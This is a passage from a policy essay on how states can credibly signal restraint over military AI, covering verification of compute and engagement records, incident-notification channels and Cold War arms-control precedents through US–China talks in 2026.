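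Because of such difficulties, some advocates of a ban would check attacks rather than weapons. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC 2018) considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that software has no autonomous option. It proposed that states keep tamper-proof records of every engagement and give a treaty organisation the records of particular engagements on request. The records would have to show that a person was in the loop, not merely on it. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann 2024) also argues that secure records could prove that humans controlled attacks by armed uncrewed vehicles. About 40 countries already have armed uncrewed aircraft.

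A dispute over Libya shows what such records might settle. According to Lawfare, a United Nations report in March 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone this way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems could do this. A sealed record of the operator's commands could have shown who was right, if both sides trusted the recorder.

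Records would not stop a state from keeping a second fleet without recorders. They would also show that an officer pressed a button, but not that he had thought about it. If one officer approved 50 attacks in a minute, each would have a valid record. But inspectors could see the times, and a rule might require a minimum interval between approvals. That would turn a vague promise of human judgement into one that a rival could check, though only after the attack, and it would slow the state's attacks somewhat.

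### Checking data centres and chips

The prospects are better for large data centres. Training an advanced model takes many specialised chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task in two. Inspectors have to check that a state's declared work follows the rules, and that it has no undeclared data centres or unreported work in known ones. They propose six largely independent layers of evidence:

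- security features built into the chips, which could log what the chips do
- network taps, which would intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use, to show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

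Several layers of verification are harder to cheat than one, because a state has to evade them all. If, for illustration, each of the six layers had a 40 per cent chance of catching a violation, and the chances were independent, together they would catch it about 95 per cent of the time. The last three, which rely on people, would catch it about 78 per cent of the time. In practice, the chances may not be independent. For example, a government that can frighten its engineers into silence would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

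The three layers that rely on people could start soonest, though nobody knows how well they would work. Some of the chip features are already common, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, because many of the devices do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. Scher and Thiergart (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024) also think that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible. They say that more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace them, though this brings back the trade-off between access and security.

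Harack and colleagues try to ease the trade-off by letting a state prove what its computers did without showing the work to its rival. In their scheme, the data centre produces a cryptographic commitment for each piece of work, a short string that, like a hash, fixes the data without revealing it. The rival later picks some pieces at random to check. The state sends the data for those pieces to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together. Software there confirms that the data match the commitments and runs the rival's secret tests, and only the result leaves the building. The state can't swap in innocent data after learning which pieces the rival has chosen, because the new data would not match the commitments.

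One version of this scheme uses "confidential computing", a security feature that some leading chips already have, and the other adds new checking devices to the network around the chips. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months of focused effort to design and install, whereas new features inside the chips would take years. They rate rules on data-centre computing as uncheckable today but checkable after five years of serious work. In *AI Verification* (April 2026), Harack again argued that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. The remaining obstacle is political will, because governments would have to pay for the system and admit each other's engineers before knowing whether it worked.

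These schemes would miss much of what matters for drones and hacking. Baker and colleagues deliberately limit their scheme to work that uses thousands of chips for several months. A drone carries its own small processor, and its owner can change its software far from any data centre. A small hacking team needs little computing power once somebody else has trained the model, and it doesn't need the developer's permission to use an open-weight model. Inspectors might therefore detect a state training a powerful new model but miss a dozen officers using an existing one to break into a power company.

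Data-centre checks could still slow the growth of hacking skill and cover hacking agents that run in the inspected buildings. Harack and colleagues suggest rules that reserve dangerous abilities for approved users, such as security researchers testing systems with permission. But a state's own military hackers would want the same approval, and if they got it, the rule would do little to reassure a rival.

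### Giving notice of an accident

Notice of an incident can work without inspectors. Take a government that puts the chance that its rival is restrained at 0.7. It then finds the rival's AI agents in one of its networks. It thinks that such an intrusion would occur with probability 0.3 if the rival is restrained, and 0.9 if it is hostile. Its trust falls to

(0.7 × 0.3)/(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.21/0.48, or about 0.44.

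That is well below the two-thirds threshold in the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, so a government with those payoffs would now race.

Suppose the rival reports that the agents strayed by accident and provides evidence that the victim can check. If restrained states manage to do this in 80 per cent of cases, and hostile states manage to fake it in 20 per cent, trust rises to

(0.21 × 0.8)/(0.21 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.2) = 0.168/0.222, or about 0.76.

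The notice raises trust above its original level. But if hostile states can always fake such a notice, trust is 0.168/(0.168 + 0.27), or about 0.38. This is lower than before the notice arrived, because every hostile state now sends one while a fifth of restrained states do not. Trust returns to two thirds only if no more than about 31 per cent of hostile states can fake a notice.

A working channel also makes silence more suspicious. With the 80 and 20 per cent figures, trust falls to about 0.16 if no notice comes. Even a restrained government would lose trust this way if its companies were as slow to notice their stray agents as OpenAI was in the Hugging Face case, so it should improve the companies' monitoring before it promises prompt notice.

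A notice that an intrusion was accidental is most believable if it arrives before the victim discovers the intrusion. A hostile state that sent one this early would reveal access it wanted to keep, while a restrained state would lose much less because it never wanted the access. Once the victim has discovered the intrusion, a hostile state loses nothing by calling it an accident. The most believable notice also lists the affected machines, the stolen passwords and the times of entry, so that the victim can compare them with its own logs.

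The sender needs reliable records for this, made before anyone knew there would be a dispute. Another article in War on the Rocks proposes that national laws require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that show any tampering. They would send narrowly defined reports to a secretariat run by both sides. The article concedes that a country with a large lead might not want to take part. If being first brings a lasting and decisive advantage, early warning helps the country behind and weakens the leader's position.

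Governments also have to decide which incidents to report. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would have to agree on a threshold and would probably need technical staff for the work. Serious warnings may get lost among trivial ones if the threshold is too low, but if it is too high, a state can stay silent about an intrusion by calling it minor. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and said an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both countries' leaders. Triolo thought a channel could stay useful when tensions rise, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

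Washington and Moscow have used a crisis channel to discuss hacking before. They extended their nuclear risk reduction centres to computer incidents in 2013, and on 31 October 2016 President Obama used the hotline to warn President Putin about interference in the American election, according to War on the Rocks. The warning concerned a deliberate act, so a channel built to prevent misunderstanding can also carry threats. According to the same article, the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 has no means of verification. Its messages will reassure only as far as the recipient can check them independently.

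### When companies send the signals

Private companies lead much of the work on AI, so a rival also watches what they agree to build. Suppose a company announces that its models may not be used to choose targets for weapons, and loses a defence contract as a result. The company bears this sunk cost, not the government, so the refusal is only weak evidence of what the defence ministry wants, even if it is good evidence of what the company wants. If the ministry can buy a similar model from a competitor, its plans may hardly change.

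A rival may learn more from how the government responds to the refusal. Suppose a restrained government would accept the company's decision in 80 per cent of cases, while one set on removing people from the loop would accept it in 30 per cent. A rival that began with even odds would put the chance of restraint at about 73 per cent if the government accepted the refusal, and at about 22 per cent if it pressed the company to give in. But a government with another supplier can look tolerant while giving up little, so acceptance is more convincing when the company is hard to replace.

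Foreigners have less reason to trust a company's refusal if its government can order companies to cooperate. They may suspect that officials wrote the refusal or will overrule it in a crisis. A company can enforce its limits only while it controls the model. When customers use a model through the company's computers, the company can see what they do, as Anthropic did with the spying campaign of 2025, and cut them off. It may be unable to see how a model is used on a military network or inside a drone. Even if it can, publishing the logs would expose its customer's operations.

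According to CSET, officials and executives can make a commitment more credible by giving compatible messages. When they contradict each other, a rival can ask what each gains by being believed. A drone maker has a reason to exaggerate its product's autonomy to attract buyers, and a ministry has a reason to play it down to calm foreigners, so neither statement is strong evidence. A seller who admits that its drones still need pilots is more believable because it may lose sales by saying so.

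A ministry could remove some contradictions by writing a company's limits into a public contract. To exceed those limits, the ministry would have to change or breach the contract, and employees on both sides might notice. This would bind the government more firmly than a speech, but it could still sign a secret contract with a less scrupulous supplier.

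## What earlier signals of restraint achieved

The suspicion that a government has quietly moved forbidden work to private suppliers is old. In November 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons, and by 1972 the United States had destroyed its stocks while reporters watched. The Soviet account was that the Americans had passed the work to universities and companies. Around the same time, the Soviet Union decided to expand its own programme, which became by far the largest in the world.

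### Nixon gives up biological weapons

*President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes a real American arsenal that included the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularaemia, three agents meant to sicken soldiers rather than kill them, and two fungi that destroy wheat and rice. The lethal stocks were meant to deter a biological attack by threatening one in return. Nixon's order, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian as *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), renounced every kind of biological warfare and limited American work to defensive research, without requiring anything in exchange.

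Nixon gave up little that his advisers valued. The *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*, written before the decision, found that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". They were unreliable and slow, and would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war. Even an expansionist American government could have given them up, so Nixon's order was weak evidence of peaceful intentions. The destruction of the stocks was much better evidence for the narrower claim that the United States no longer had such weapons.

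The order also contained a secret exception allowing research into the "offensive aspects" of biological agents where this was necessary to work out a defence. This was reasonable, since nobody can make a vaccine against a weapon without knowing something about it. But a Soviet spy who read the order would have had reason for doubt, because the same research can be used for attack or defence.

In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a team of four to former weapons facilities that the Americans were turning into cancer laboratories. The conversion had hardly begun, so the visitors saw a building much as the Army had left it, and Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) draws on interviews with former Soviet weapons scientists. All those who had worked in the secret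 laboratories had been told in briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service, that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known this was false. They had little reason to correct it, since military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to win money for new weapons.

Americans helped to sustain Soviet suspicions of a secret American biological programme. In 1970 a US Army journal led with an article on "ethnic weapons", hypothetical agents that would harm only some races. Soviet military journals rarely printed such articles without official approval, so Soviet officers may have assumed that the Pentagon had approved this one. American intelligence also used a double agent, the Soviet general Dmitri Polyakov, to pass Moscow false reports of a secret programme. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*,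 asks whether the deceivers were "a little too clever". Soviet leaders stepped up their own biological work in January 1973, at about the time the false reports reached them. However, Zilinskas dates the decision to build the new Soviet programme to between 1969 and 1971, so the deception may have reinforced that decision without causing it.

The Soviet Union also had reasons for its biological weapons programme that had nothing to do with American intentions. Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and Soviet biology had fallen far behind. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said nobody in the party leadership would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine, but most of the scientists he and his co-author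 interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov was the programme's most influential advocate.

Soviet planners also seem to have found biological weapons more useful than Nixon's advisers did. Former scientists described plans to spread disease among Americans who had survived a nuclear war, and others thought the intended target was China. If Soviet leaders did value the weapons this highly, their situation was closer to a Prisoner's Dilemma than to a Stag Hunt, and a rival's disarmament would not have removed the temptation to arm. Zilinskas thinks Nixon's decision may still have helped the Soviet officials who considered biological weapons pointless, but they lost the argument.

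The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Britain's draft had banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a text without either, so a state that meant to cheat gave up nothing by signing. The convention came into force in 1975. The first defector from the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached the West in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a breach that stays hidden for 14 years leaves a government better off unless it values next year's payoff at 95 per cent or more of this year's.

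The United States nevertheless lost little by going first. It still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it had stopped paying for an arsenal it did not expect to use. A war might have changed that assessment, because American doctors would have faced engineered diseases they had never heard of.

### Gorbachev's withdrawals

The Soviet programme continued under Mikhail Gorbachev, even while he was sending some of the most persuasive signals of restraint of the Cold War. On 7 December 1988 he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people, about a tenth, within two years. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. The cuts in Europe included 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft. Gorbachev made none of this conditional on Western cuts.

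NATO had long feared a sudden Soviet armoured attack on West Germany, and these forces would have led it. Gorbachev also promised to withdraw assault troops and units with river-crossing equipment, which an invading army needs more than a defending one. A government planning an invasion would have lost much more from these withdrawals than one that wanted to keep what it had. Western governments could watch the trains leave, and the Soviet Union could not have brought whole divisions back unnoticed.

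The new American administration did not trust Gorbachev at once. In January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, said that the Cold War was not over and that Gorbachev might be trying to make trouble within the Western alliance. President George H. W. Bush spent his first months reviewing policy. In May he proposed that both sides cut their troops in Europe to equal levels, and in November 1990 NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed a treaty limiting tanks, artillery and aircraft.

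Kydd treats the period as a case of reassurance by costly signals, in which the 1988 cuts were one of several steps. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union had accepted inspections and agreed to destroy 1,846 missiles, while the United States agreed to destroy 846. It completed its withdrawal from Afghanistan in February 1989. Later that year it let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall without sending in its army. On Kydd's reading, an expansionist Soviet Union would have refused these steps, and Western leaders changed their minds as the steps added up. The slow start fits this account, since a distrustful government should want more than one signal.

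The main objection is that Gorbachev could not afford to do anything else. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that economic decline left Soviet leaders with few alternatives to retreat. Some American conservatives go further and credit President Reagan's military build-up with forcing the change. If the conservatives are right, the case supports relying on strength at least as much as reassurance. John Foster Dulles had also attributed the Soviet cut of 1956 to economic need.

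Economic weakness can explain the size of a military cut better than it explains the choice of units. Suppose it would have made any Soviet government dismiss half a million soldiers, whether that government sought security or expansion. The West could then have learned nothing about Soviet intentions from the number alone. But suppose also that 80 per cent of security-seeking governments would have disbanded the tank divisions nearest to NATO, while only 20 per cent of expansionist ones would have done so, because the rest would have saved money elsewhere first. A Western government that had seen a one in three chance that the Soviet Union sought security would have raised its estimate to two in three once those divisions were disbanded. Economic weakness may therefore have made Gorbachev want better relations, while his choice of cuts made that wish believable. The argument is weaker for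 the Soviet decision to give up control of eastern Europe, because keeping it by force would have been ruinously expensive.

In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged large concessions without negotiating a treaty. On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He also took bombers off alert and invited Moscow to respond. Eight days later Gorbachev pledged similar cuts, including to nuclear artillery shells, short-range missile warheads and nuclear mines. The exchange resembles Osgood's proposal to start with a concession and invite one in return, except that the first concession was very large.

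The 1991 cuts to short-range nuclear weapons were also easier to make than they looked. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev that August, and both governments feared that a collapsing Soviet state would lose track of its smaller nuclear weapons. Germany had reunited, so short-range American missiles fired from there would have landed on countries that were no longer enemies. Bush therefore gave up weapons that had lost much of their purpose, and the Soviets promised to lock up the ones he feared would go missing. The arrangement did not let either side inspect the other's warheads. American officials later said they were concerned that Russia had not entirely kept its promises, and outsiders still don't know exactly how many warheads it destroyed.

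### Rules for meetings at sea

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 did not require the United States or the Soviet Union to disarm. The Soviet navy grew during the 1960s, and its ships met American ones more often. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the United States proposed talks in 1968 after several collisions and dangerous flights. Nixon's visit to Moscow gave the negotiators a deadline, and John Warner, the American secretary of the navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement there on 25 May 1972.

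Under the agreement, ships must stay well clear of each other and may not manoeuvre through the other side's formations. They may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at each other in mock attacks, or shine searchlights at a ship's bridge. Pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships. The two navies report complaints through the naval attachés at their embassies and meet every year to review them.

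Each navy gave up a way of harassing the other. Even an expansionist state would make that small sacrifice, because it would rather choose when to start a war than be drawn into one by a confrontation between two angry captains. Signing therefore revealed little about either government's wider aims. But both navies could benefit from a rule that made collisions less likely without knowing those aims, and a captain could see at once whether the ship in front of him was following it.

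Incidents became fewer and less severe after 1972, but they did not stop. A book by the historian David Winkler lists more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies, or about seven a year, according to a review by the Naval Historical Foundation (2018). This figure is hard to compare with earlier ones because a complaints procedure gives crews a reason to record incidents they might once have ignored.

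The agreement also coincided with détente, the general easing of tension in the early 1970s, which might have calmed the two navies anyway. Technology can also reduce incidents. According to the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018), air clashes between 1945 and 1960 killed more than 100 American and Soviet airmen, many of them on American missions to find out what the Soviet military was building. Such clashes became much rarer once American satellites could gather this information, even though the two sides had made no agreement.

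The American and Russian navies mostly kept to the Incidents at Sea Agreement even as relations between their countries worsened. In 2012 officers from both sides celebrated its fortieth anniversary together. Two Russian jets and a helicopter buzzed the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in April 2016, and Russian aircraft had done the same to the ship in the Black Sea two years earlier. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, calls the 2016 incidents "rare hiccups" in 44 years. He wrote a history of the agreement and spoke at the anniversary, so he may be generous to it, but the two navies met so often that they would have had chances for many more such incidents. By the fiftieth anniversary Russia had invaded Ukraine, and Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, expected no celebration.

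The rules worked less well where the two sides disagreed about the law. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped the American ships *Yorktown* and *Caron* in the Black Sea, in waters where the Soviet Union said foreign warships needed its permission to sail. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* makes a related argument against copying the 1972 text for China. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted free access to the oceans, whereas the United States and China interpret the law of the sea in opposing ways. Its second objection is that coastguards, fishing trawlers and small cargo ships do most of the harassing for China, and an agreement between navies would not cover them. Its third objection, that the Chinese navy has no global reach, is now outdated.

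An agreement on encounters between autonomous craft would have the same two weaknesses. It would help only where each side accepts the other's right to be there, and either side could evade it by assigning its drones to an agency that had not signed.

### The pledge against commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal intellectual property for commercial gain, or knowingly help anyone else to do so. The promise did not cover spying for military or political purposes. China denied stealing trade secrets, so by its own account it gave up nothing. If American accusations were true, keeping the promise meant giving up a cheap source of technology.

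The best-known evidence comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), in which the American security company FireEye counted 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that it believed to be in China or to support the Chinese state. Of these intrusions, 182 affected American organisations. FireEye recorded more than 70 active intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Lawfare reads FireEye's chart as showing 60 to 70 a month in 2014 and fewer than ten a month from the autumn of 2015.

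The monthly figures must count a long intrusion again in every month that it lasted, because 60 new break-ins a month would have added up to 720 in 2014 alone, far more than the 262 that the company found in more than three years. The monthly figure could therefore fall because victims were throwing hackers out sooner, even if hackers were breaking in just as often. It could also fall because hackers were getting better at hiding, since it covers only what the company could see, mostly on its customers' networks. Still, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*, intelligence officials quietly agreed that there had been a decline.

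In June 2016 Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) reported that China appeared to be keeping the pledge. But much of the fall had come before the pledge existed:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2013 | Xi announces a campaign against corruption, which later targets officials who use state resources for private ends |
| February 2013 | Mandiant, which FireEye later bought, blames a Chinese army unit for years of commercial theft |
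| May 2014 | The United States charges five officers of that unit |
| Mid-2014 | The number of active intrusions starts to fall |
| August and September 2015 | Newspapers report that Washington is preparing sanctions |
| 25 September 2015 | Obama and Xi announce the pledge |
| 31 December 2015 | China reorganises its military hackers under a new force |

The pledge cannot have caused a decline that began more than a year earlier. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* reports that the steepest fall came in the summer before the two leaders met. The threat of sanctions could explain that timing, but FireEye suggests that China may have wanted to avoid embarrassing headlines during Xi's visit. The pledge may still have helped keep the numbers down afterwards, but the chart can't show whether it did, because they might have stayed low anyway.

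Chinese reforms are another possible explanation for the fall. If officers had been hacking companies for their own profit, a government that wanted control of its hackers would have stopped them whatever Washington did. Mike Oppenheim, a manager at the security company, told FCW that the reorganisation of December 2015 might also have caused an "administrative lull". Such a lull would end once the new force was working. But most of the fall came before the reorganisation, so of the reforms, only the earlier ones could have started it.

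Kevin Mandia, the company's chief executive, gave some of the credit to the charges against the five officers and some to his own firm's 2013 report. He had a commercial interest in crediting the report, but the timing makes both explanations plausible. John Carlin, who led the Justice Department's work against economic espionage, also emphasised the charges. The American government had little prospect of arresting the officers, so if the charges worked, it was probably because they showed that the government could identify individual hackers and was willing to name them publicly.

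Chinese groups kept hacking companies after the pledge. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of them broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan, including those of semiconductor firms, an aerospace company and a healthcare organisation. In several cases investigators saw no data leave, and in others the hackers wanted navigation technology, which has both military and commercial uses. The pledge forbade stealing such technology for a Chinese company but not for the Chinese navy, and American investigators can seldom trace a stolen file far enough to learn which one received it.

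Two years later, American officials openly accused China of breaking its word. In November 2018 the US trade representative reported that Chinese commercial hacking had continued and grown. The next month the Justice Department charged two Chinese men over a hacking campaign that allegedly ran from 2006 to 2018 in association with the Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence service. China denied the accusations, which Washington had reason to publicise because it was fighting a trade war with China. If the charges were accurate, though, some commercial theft never stopped, and part of the earlier decline may reflect a shift from army hackers to more careful civilian ones.

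### Visibility, reciprocity and enforcement

A rival's tanks are easier to count than its laboratories, and the outcomes of the two Soviet cases reflect that difference. But visibility helps only if the rival can see what it fears. Petrovsky could walk through the American laboratories and still suspect that the work had moved elsewhere, because work on biological weapons, unlike a tank army, needs little space and could be moved to a university. Nor could the West learn from Gorbachev's withdrawals that Soviet laboratories were still making weapons out of plague and smallpox, so a state that is right to believe in a rival's restraint in one field may be wrong to assume it in another. Hacking tools and drone software are more like laboratories than tanks because they are easier to hide.

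None of the four cases shows that a first step reliably brings a quick reply. Nixon's first step did not bring one, and Gorbachev waited months for a substantial response to his speech. The reply to the September 1991 step took only eight days, but by then each side had seen years of evidence about the other. Reciprocity was simplest at sea, where a captain who harassed a ship could expect the same treatment on another day. That threat was small, immediate and easy to believe, whereas the United States could not have responded to a secret biological programme it did not know about.

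The hacking pledge offers the strongest support for relying on strength rather than reassurance. China made it under threat of sanctions, after the United States had shown that it could name the hackers. But China also had to believe that a promise would spare it the sanctions, and the threat may also have weakened once the two leaders reached an agreement. Enforcement of the naval agreement was gentler and lasted longer. The American and Soviet navies met each year to discuss complaints, and both had crews to protect.

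Agreements without penalties can still be informative when a state abandons them. In 2023, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building agreement. War on the Rocks points out that departures from expected behaviour can give early warning, although in this case Russia had already launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

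Four cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most. If visibility, reciprocity and enforcement are each present or absent, there are eight combinations, and four cases can cover at most half of them. Economic decline, détente and bureaucratic reform were also at work at the same time as the signals. All four cases involve the United States, and three involve the same rival. Historians know the American side much better because Russia still keeps the documents on the biological programme secret.

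The cases are also unusual because they are famous. A gesture that a rival never noticed leaves little trace in the archives, and a collision that was avoided gets little attention. A fairer test would count how often the other side responded to every serious offer of restraint, including those that failed.

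## What states have signalled about military AI since 2023

Since 2023 governments have signalled restraint over military AI by publishing rules, signing declarations and describing private understandings between leaders. Some of these efforts have succeeded and others have failed. A rival can judge each signal by what the sender gives up, how clearly it separates permitted from forbidden conduct, and whether an outsider could notice a breach.

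### American rules and a nuclear promise

In January 2023 the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person in the loop. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. Automatic missile defences on crewed warships are exempt from review, and the deputy defence secretary can waive it for other weapons if the military need is urgent.

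The directive's reviews take time, which imposes some burden, but they also protect American troops from faulty weapons, so even an expansionist government would want them. The word "appropriate" in the directive allows almost any arrangement. Because the directive is departmental policy and not a statute, the board that Hegseth created in January 2026 could presumably waive parts of it.

In February 2023 the United States presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and in November published a final version. States that endorse it say they will review the legality of their systems, test them, train the people who use them and be able to switch off a system that acts in unintended ways. The declaration is not binding and provides for no inspections. More than 50 governments had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had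 not. The declaration mostly repeats American policy, so it required the United States to change little and gave China hardly any new evidence of American intentions. It may still prevent some accidents if allies adopt the same standards.

The first version of the declaration also asked states to keep people in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. The final version dropped this, but when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as War on the Rocks quotes it. Both governments included the commitment in their accounts of the meeting.

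This was the clearest signal of the period, because it concerned a single decision and the two governments described it in matching terms. It demanded little of either government, since neither leader is likely to have wanted software to make that decision and neither side offered a way to check compliance. It did not cover software that detects attacks or recommends a response.

At United Nations talks on military AI in 2026, numerous participants also stressed that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. When almost every government makes the same promise, observers learn little about any one government's intentions, though a government that refuses does stand out.

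### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands started a series of conferences on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), partly to widen the discussion beyond autonomous weapons, according to Just Security (2026). Governments met in The Hague in 2023, in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The organisers did not invite Russia because it had invaded Ukraine, so Russia could not use the conferences to signal its position on military AI.

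The United States and China both supported the short call to action from The Hague. Of the two, only the United States endorsed a more detailed text in Seoul, and neither signed in 2026. According to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*, there is little doubt that their refusal made other countries more hesitant.

By then the process was drawing on more specific demands. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes a September 2025 report by a commission of experts. The commission wanted military AI to comply with international law, people to be responsible for it from design to use, a permanent dialogue between governments, and a ban on AI ever authorising a nuclear strike. Clear demands are easier to break than a general call for responsibility, so a state commits itself to more by signing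 up to them. The nuclear ban is unlikely to explain why the two powers refused, since they had accepted much the same principle in Lima.

When a signal is easy to send, refusing to send it can be more informative than sending it. Suppose 90 per cent of security seekers and 80 per cent of expansionists would sign a declaration. A signature then raises trust from 50 per cent to only 53, but a refusal lowers it to 33. A refusal is weaker evidence if the government dislikes international declarations in general. If 30 per cent of both kinds would refuse for that reason alone, a refusal lowers trust only to about 46 per cent. This may well apply to the Trump administration. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit in November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

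Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". As Newswav explains it, they want responsible limits on military AI but fear that a less conscientious enemy will exploit them. The same fear arises in a Stag Hunt, so if Brekelmans meant only that, better evidence about the rival could still change what governments do.

Kenya has announced that it will host a fourth meeting in Nairobi in April 2027, though some had expected the one in Spain to be the last.

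### A dialogue and an incident channel

The United States and China did more in private talks. On 20 September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, mentions AI in one sentence at the end of a report on trade. According to War on the Rocks, the Americans proposed a dialogue in which each side would notify the other of incidents involving AI and national security. Bessent said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency".

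Xi visited the White House later that week. The US government then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The two sides also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

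China's published account of the meeting affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", while the American account described an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Before the meeting, Trump had said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. Afterwards he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He claimed that the United States was at least a year ahead of China and added, "I'm not looking to open it up."

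A government gives up almost nothing by setting up an incident channel. Its notices reassure the other side only when they report failures that embarrass the government sending them. The September agreement was therefore a promise to send such notices in future, and the recipient can partly check whether the other side keeps it. If the United States finds ten stray Chinese agents in its networks but had received notice of only eight, it knows that China did not report the other two, although it learns nothing about intrusions that neither side noticed.

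In November Bessent said the two governments had "begun that important work" by establishing the dialogue. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, also quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He described the incident channel as still being set up.

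It is unclear whether the promised November session took place. VOA had reported that the next round would probably coincide with the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November. VOA, the *Straits Times* and the Chinese *Global Times* covered the leaders' meeting but mentioned no separate session. The leaders' conversation may have replaced it, or officials may have met quietly.

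Experts had not expected much. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was to start discussing how each country sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do at home to reduce them. Others thought that even a first exchange of information about recent incidents would show that the two governments meant to keep the channel open. Neither government announced such an exchange.

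### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

On 20 November, the day after the presidents met, Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding to CNBC in three ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a person. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays Xinhua's account, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That account does not mention weapons or armed forces.

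These wordings would have quite different effects on the weapons and software in question:

| Wording | A general launches 5,000 drones that choose their own targets | A warship's missile defence fires automatically | Military software breaks into a power grid by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bessent: people involved in any military decision AI makes | Forbidden if each strike is a decision | Forbidden, read literally | Forbidden |
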